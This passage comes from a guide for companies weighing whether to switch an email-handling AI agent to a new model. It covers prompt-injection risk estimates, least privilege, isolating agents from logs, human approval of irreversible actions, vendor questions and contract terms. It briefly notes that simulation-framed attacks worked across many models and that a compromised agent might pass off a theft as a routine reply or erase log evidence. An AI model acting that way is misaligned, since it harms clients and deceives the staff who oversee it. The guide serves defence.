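| Expected loss per month | $5,000 | $2,000 | $40,000 |

The new model cuts the expected number of compromises by 60% if nothing else changes. With wider access, the company should expect twice as many compromises as before and eight times the loss, because each compromise can now reach payments. The wider access alone adds $38,000 a month to the new model's expected loss. It may be worthwhile if it saves more than that in staff time, but the company should decide on it separately from the choice of model.

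The company's own test is too small to measure a success rate as low as 0.2%, because 300 scenarios would probably produce one successful attack or none. The estimate would have to come from a much larger test, run by the vendor or an outsider under conditions close to the company's own. The company should also repeat the calculation with a higher rate. At 0.6%, the wider access would mean six compromises a month.

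Test rates also aren't forecasts, because real attackers may be more or less skilled than the testers. But Dziemian and colleagues point out that even low rates matter when agents process thousands of outside items a day.

Some months can also be much worse than the average. One successful attack email sent to 500 mailboxes could cause a year's worth of compromises in an afternoon. Limiting how many messages or files the agent can send per hour would reduce that loss, whichever model the company chose.

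### Protections that shouldn't depend on the model

The company should be able to limit the damage even if the model does exactly what an attacker wants. In Gray Swan's competition, nearly identical attacks that presented the situation as a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks isn't enough and that developers also need to constrain what agents can do.

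Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as necessary. An agent that drafts replies doesn't need permission to send them. If it needs one client's folder, it shouldn't be able to open every client's. The company should enforce these limits through account permissions in the mail and file systems, because a model can ignore an instruction not to open a folder.

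Isolation keeps a successful attack from spreading. One agent could read outside email with no access to private files and pass a short, fixed set of fields, such as the sender, date and invoice number, to a second agent that can read those files. The second agent would never see the email's full text, though the company would still have to check the fields. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends isolating agents from logs so that they can't write to them, which stops a compromised agent from erasing the evidence.

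A person should approve any action that is hard to reverse, such as paying a new account, deleting records or sending a client's file outside the company. The six agencies' guidance says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The approval screen should take the recipient, attachment and amount directly from the pending action. A compromised agent might describe a theft as a routine reply, and a person who read only that description would approve it.

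If staff approval stops nine in ten harmful actions, it reduces the two expected compromises in the table to 0.2. But staff who have to approve 200 harmless actions a day may stop reading them, so the company should ask for approval rarely and plant harmful requests to test whether staff reject them.

The agencies go further and say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out most mailboxes. Many companies will find this too strict, but it is a good reason to start with a shared inbox for general enquiries instead of the finance director's email.

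### Making the decision

| Decision | When it is appropriate | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The new model meets every pass mark, and the protections outside it work | Switch with the same permissions; keep the old version available in case of problems |
| Accept with limited permissions | The model does well at some tasks but fails, or hasn't been tested, on particular actions | Let the agent read and draft, for example, but not send or delete |
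| Ask the vendor for named evidence | The company's own results are acceptable, but a missing fact could change the decision | Ask for that fact by a fixed date, such as the success rate of email attacks on the version for sale |
| Wait | The new model is worse on a harm that matters and limits on permissions can't contain it, or the vendor won't supply essential evidence | Keep the old model and test again after the next release |

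The company in the example should probably accept the new model with limited permissions. The model was more robust than its predecessor, but the refusal result was inconclusive, so the company could run more legitimate tasks or begin with one team. If any of the 19 failures involved a client's file leaving the company, the new model has missed the first pass mark, and the company should remove the agent's permission to send files to outsiders. The company can wait to widen access until it has several months of records from actual use.

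Waiting also carries risks. The old model failed in 30 of the 300 scenarios, and the company remains exposed to those failures for as long as it uses the model. The vendor may also withdraw the old version. Before rejecting a new model because of its failures, a company should check whether the old one fails more often in the same ways.

### Questions for the vendor

Vague questions tend to get marketing material in reply. These ask for facts that the vendor should have or be able to find:

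1. Which exact version did you test, and is it the one we will receive?
2. How often did attacks succeed against an agent that reads email, per attempt and per scenario, with safeguards on and off?
3. How did the old model do against the same attacks?
4. On which measures did the new model do worse?
5. Which safeguards come with the programming interface, and how often do they block legitimate work?
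6. Does another model ever answer in place of the one we chose, and where would we see that?
7. Who outside your company tested this version, and can we read their report?
8. Which security threats do you know about but can't resolve?
9. Which flaws have people reported since the release, and which have you fixed?

The eighth question is based on ETSI's standard, which requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, so that operators can plan for them. For the ninth, Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving each AI safety hazard an identification number, much as the software industry already does for security flaws. A customer could then check whether a vendor had fixed a particular problem instead of relying on a general assurance.

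### Contract terms

An answer in an email may not bind the vendor, so the company should put the important answers in the contract. A draft clause for US government purchases is a useful template. GSA (2026), the agency that buys for much of the federal government, published it for comment in June. PubKGroup reports that it would require notice of incidents within 72 hours. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain that its requirements would also cover companies further down the supply chain that hadn't signed the main contract. That matters to a buyer whose email agent and model come from different companies.

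| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice before the vendor changes the model, its safeguards or the model it falls back on, with the right to keep the old version until then |
| Incident notice | A report within 72 hours of any incident that may affect the company's data or agent, with the same duty on the vendor's suppliers |
| Test rights | Permission to attack the company's own test system without losing the account, and to share the results with advisers |
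| Security claims | The specific claims the company relied on, with the version, test conditions and date |

The notice period should be long enough for the company to repeat its comparison. According to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, organisations should treat major updates as significant changes under the European standard and reassess their security measures. Urgent security fixes need an exception, since a 30-day wait would leave customers exposed, but the vendor can still give them same-day notice of what it changed.

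A small customer may not be able to negotiate any of this, but it can still choose a fixed model version where the vendor offers one. It can also rerun the same 50 or so scenarios every month, because the vendor can change the safeguards without changing the model's name. A set that small will miss minor regressions, but it should catch a change that makes the agent start obeying instructions it used to ignore.
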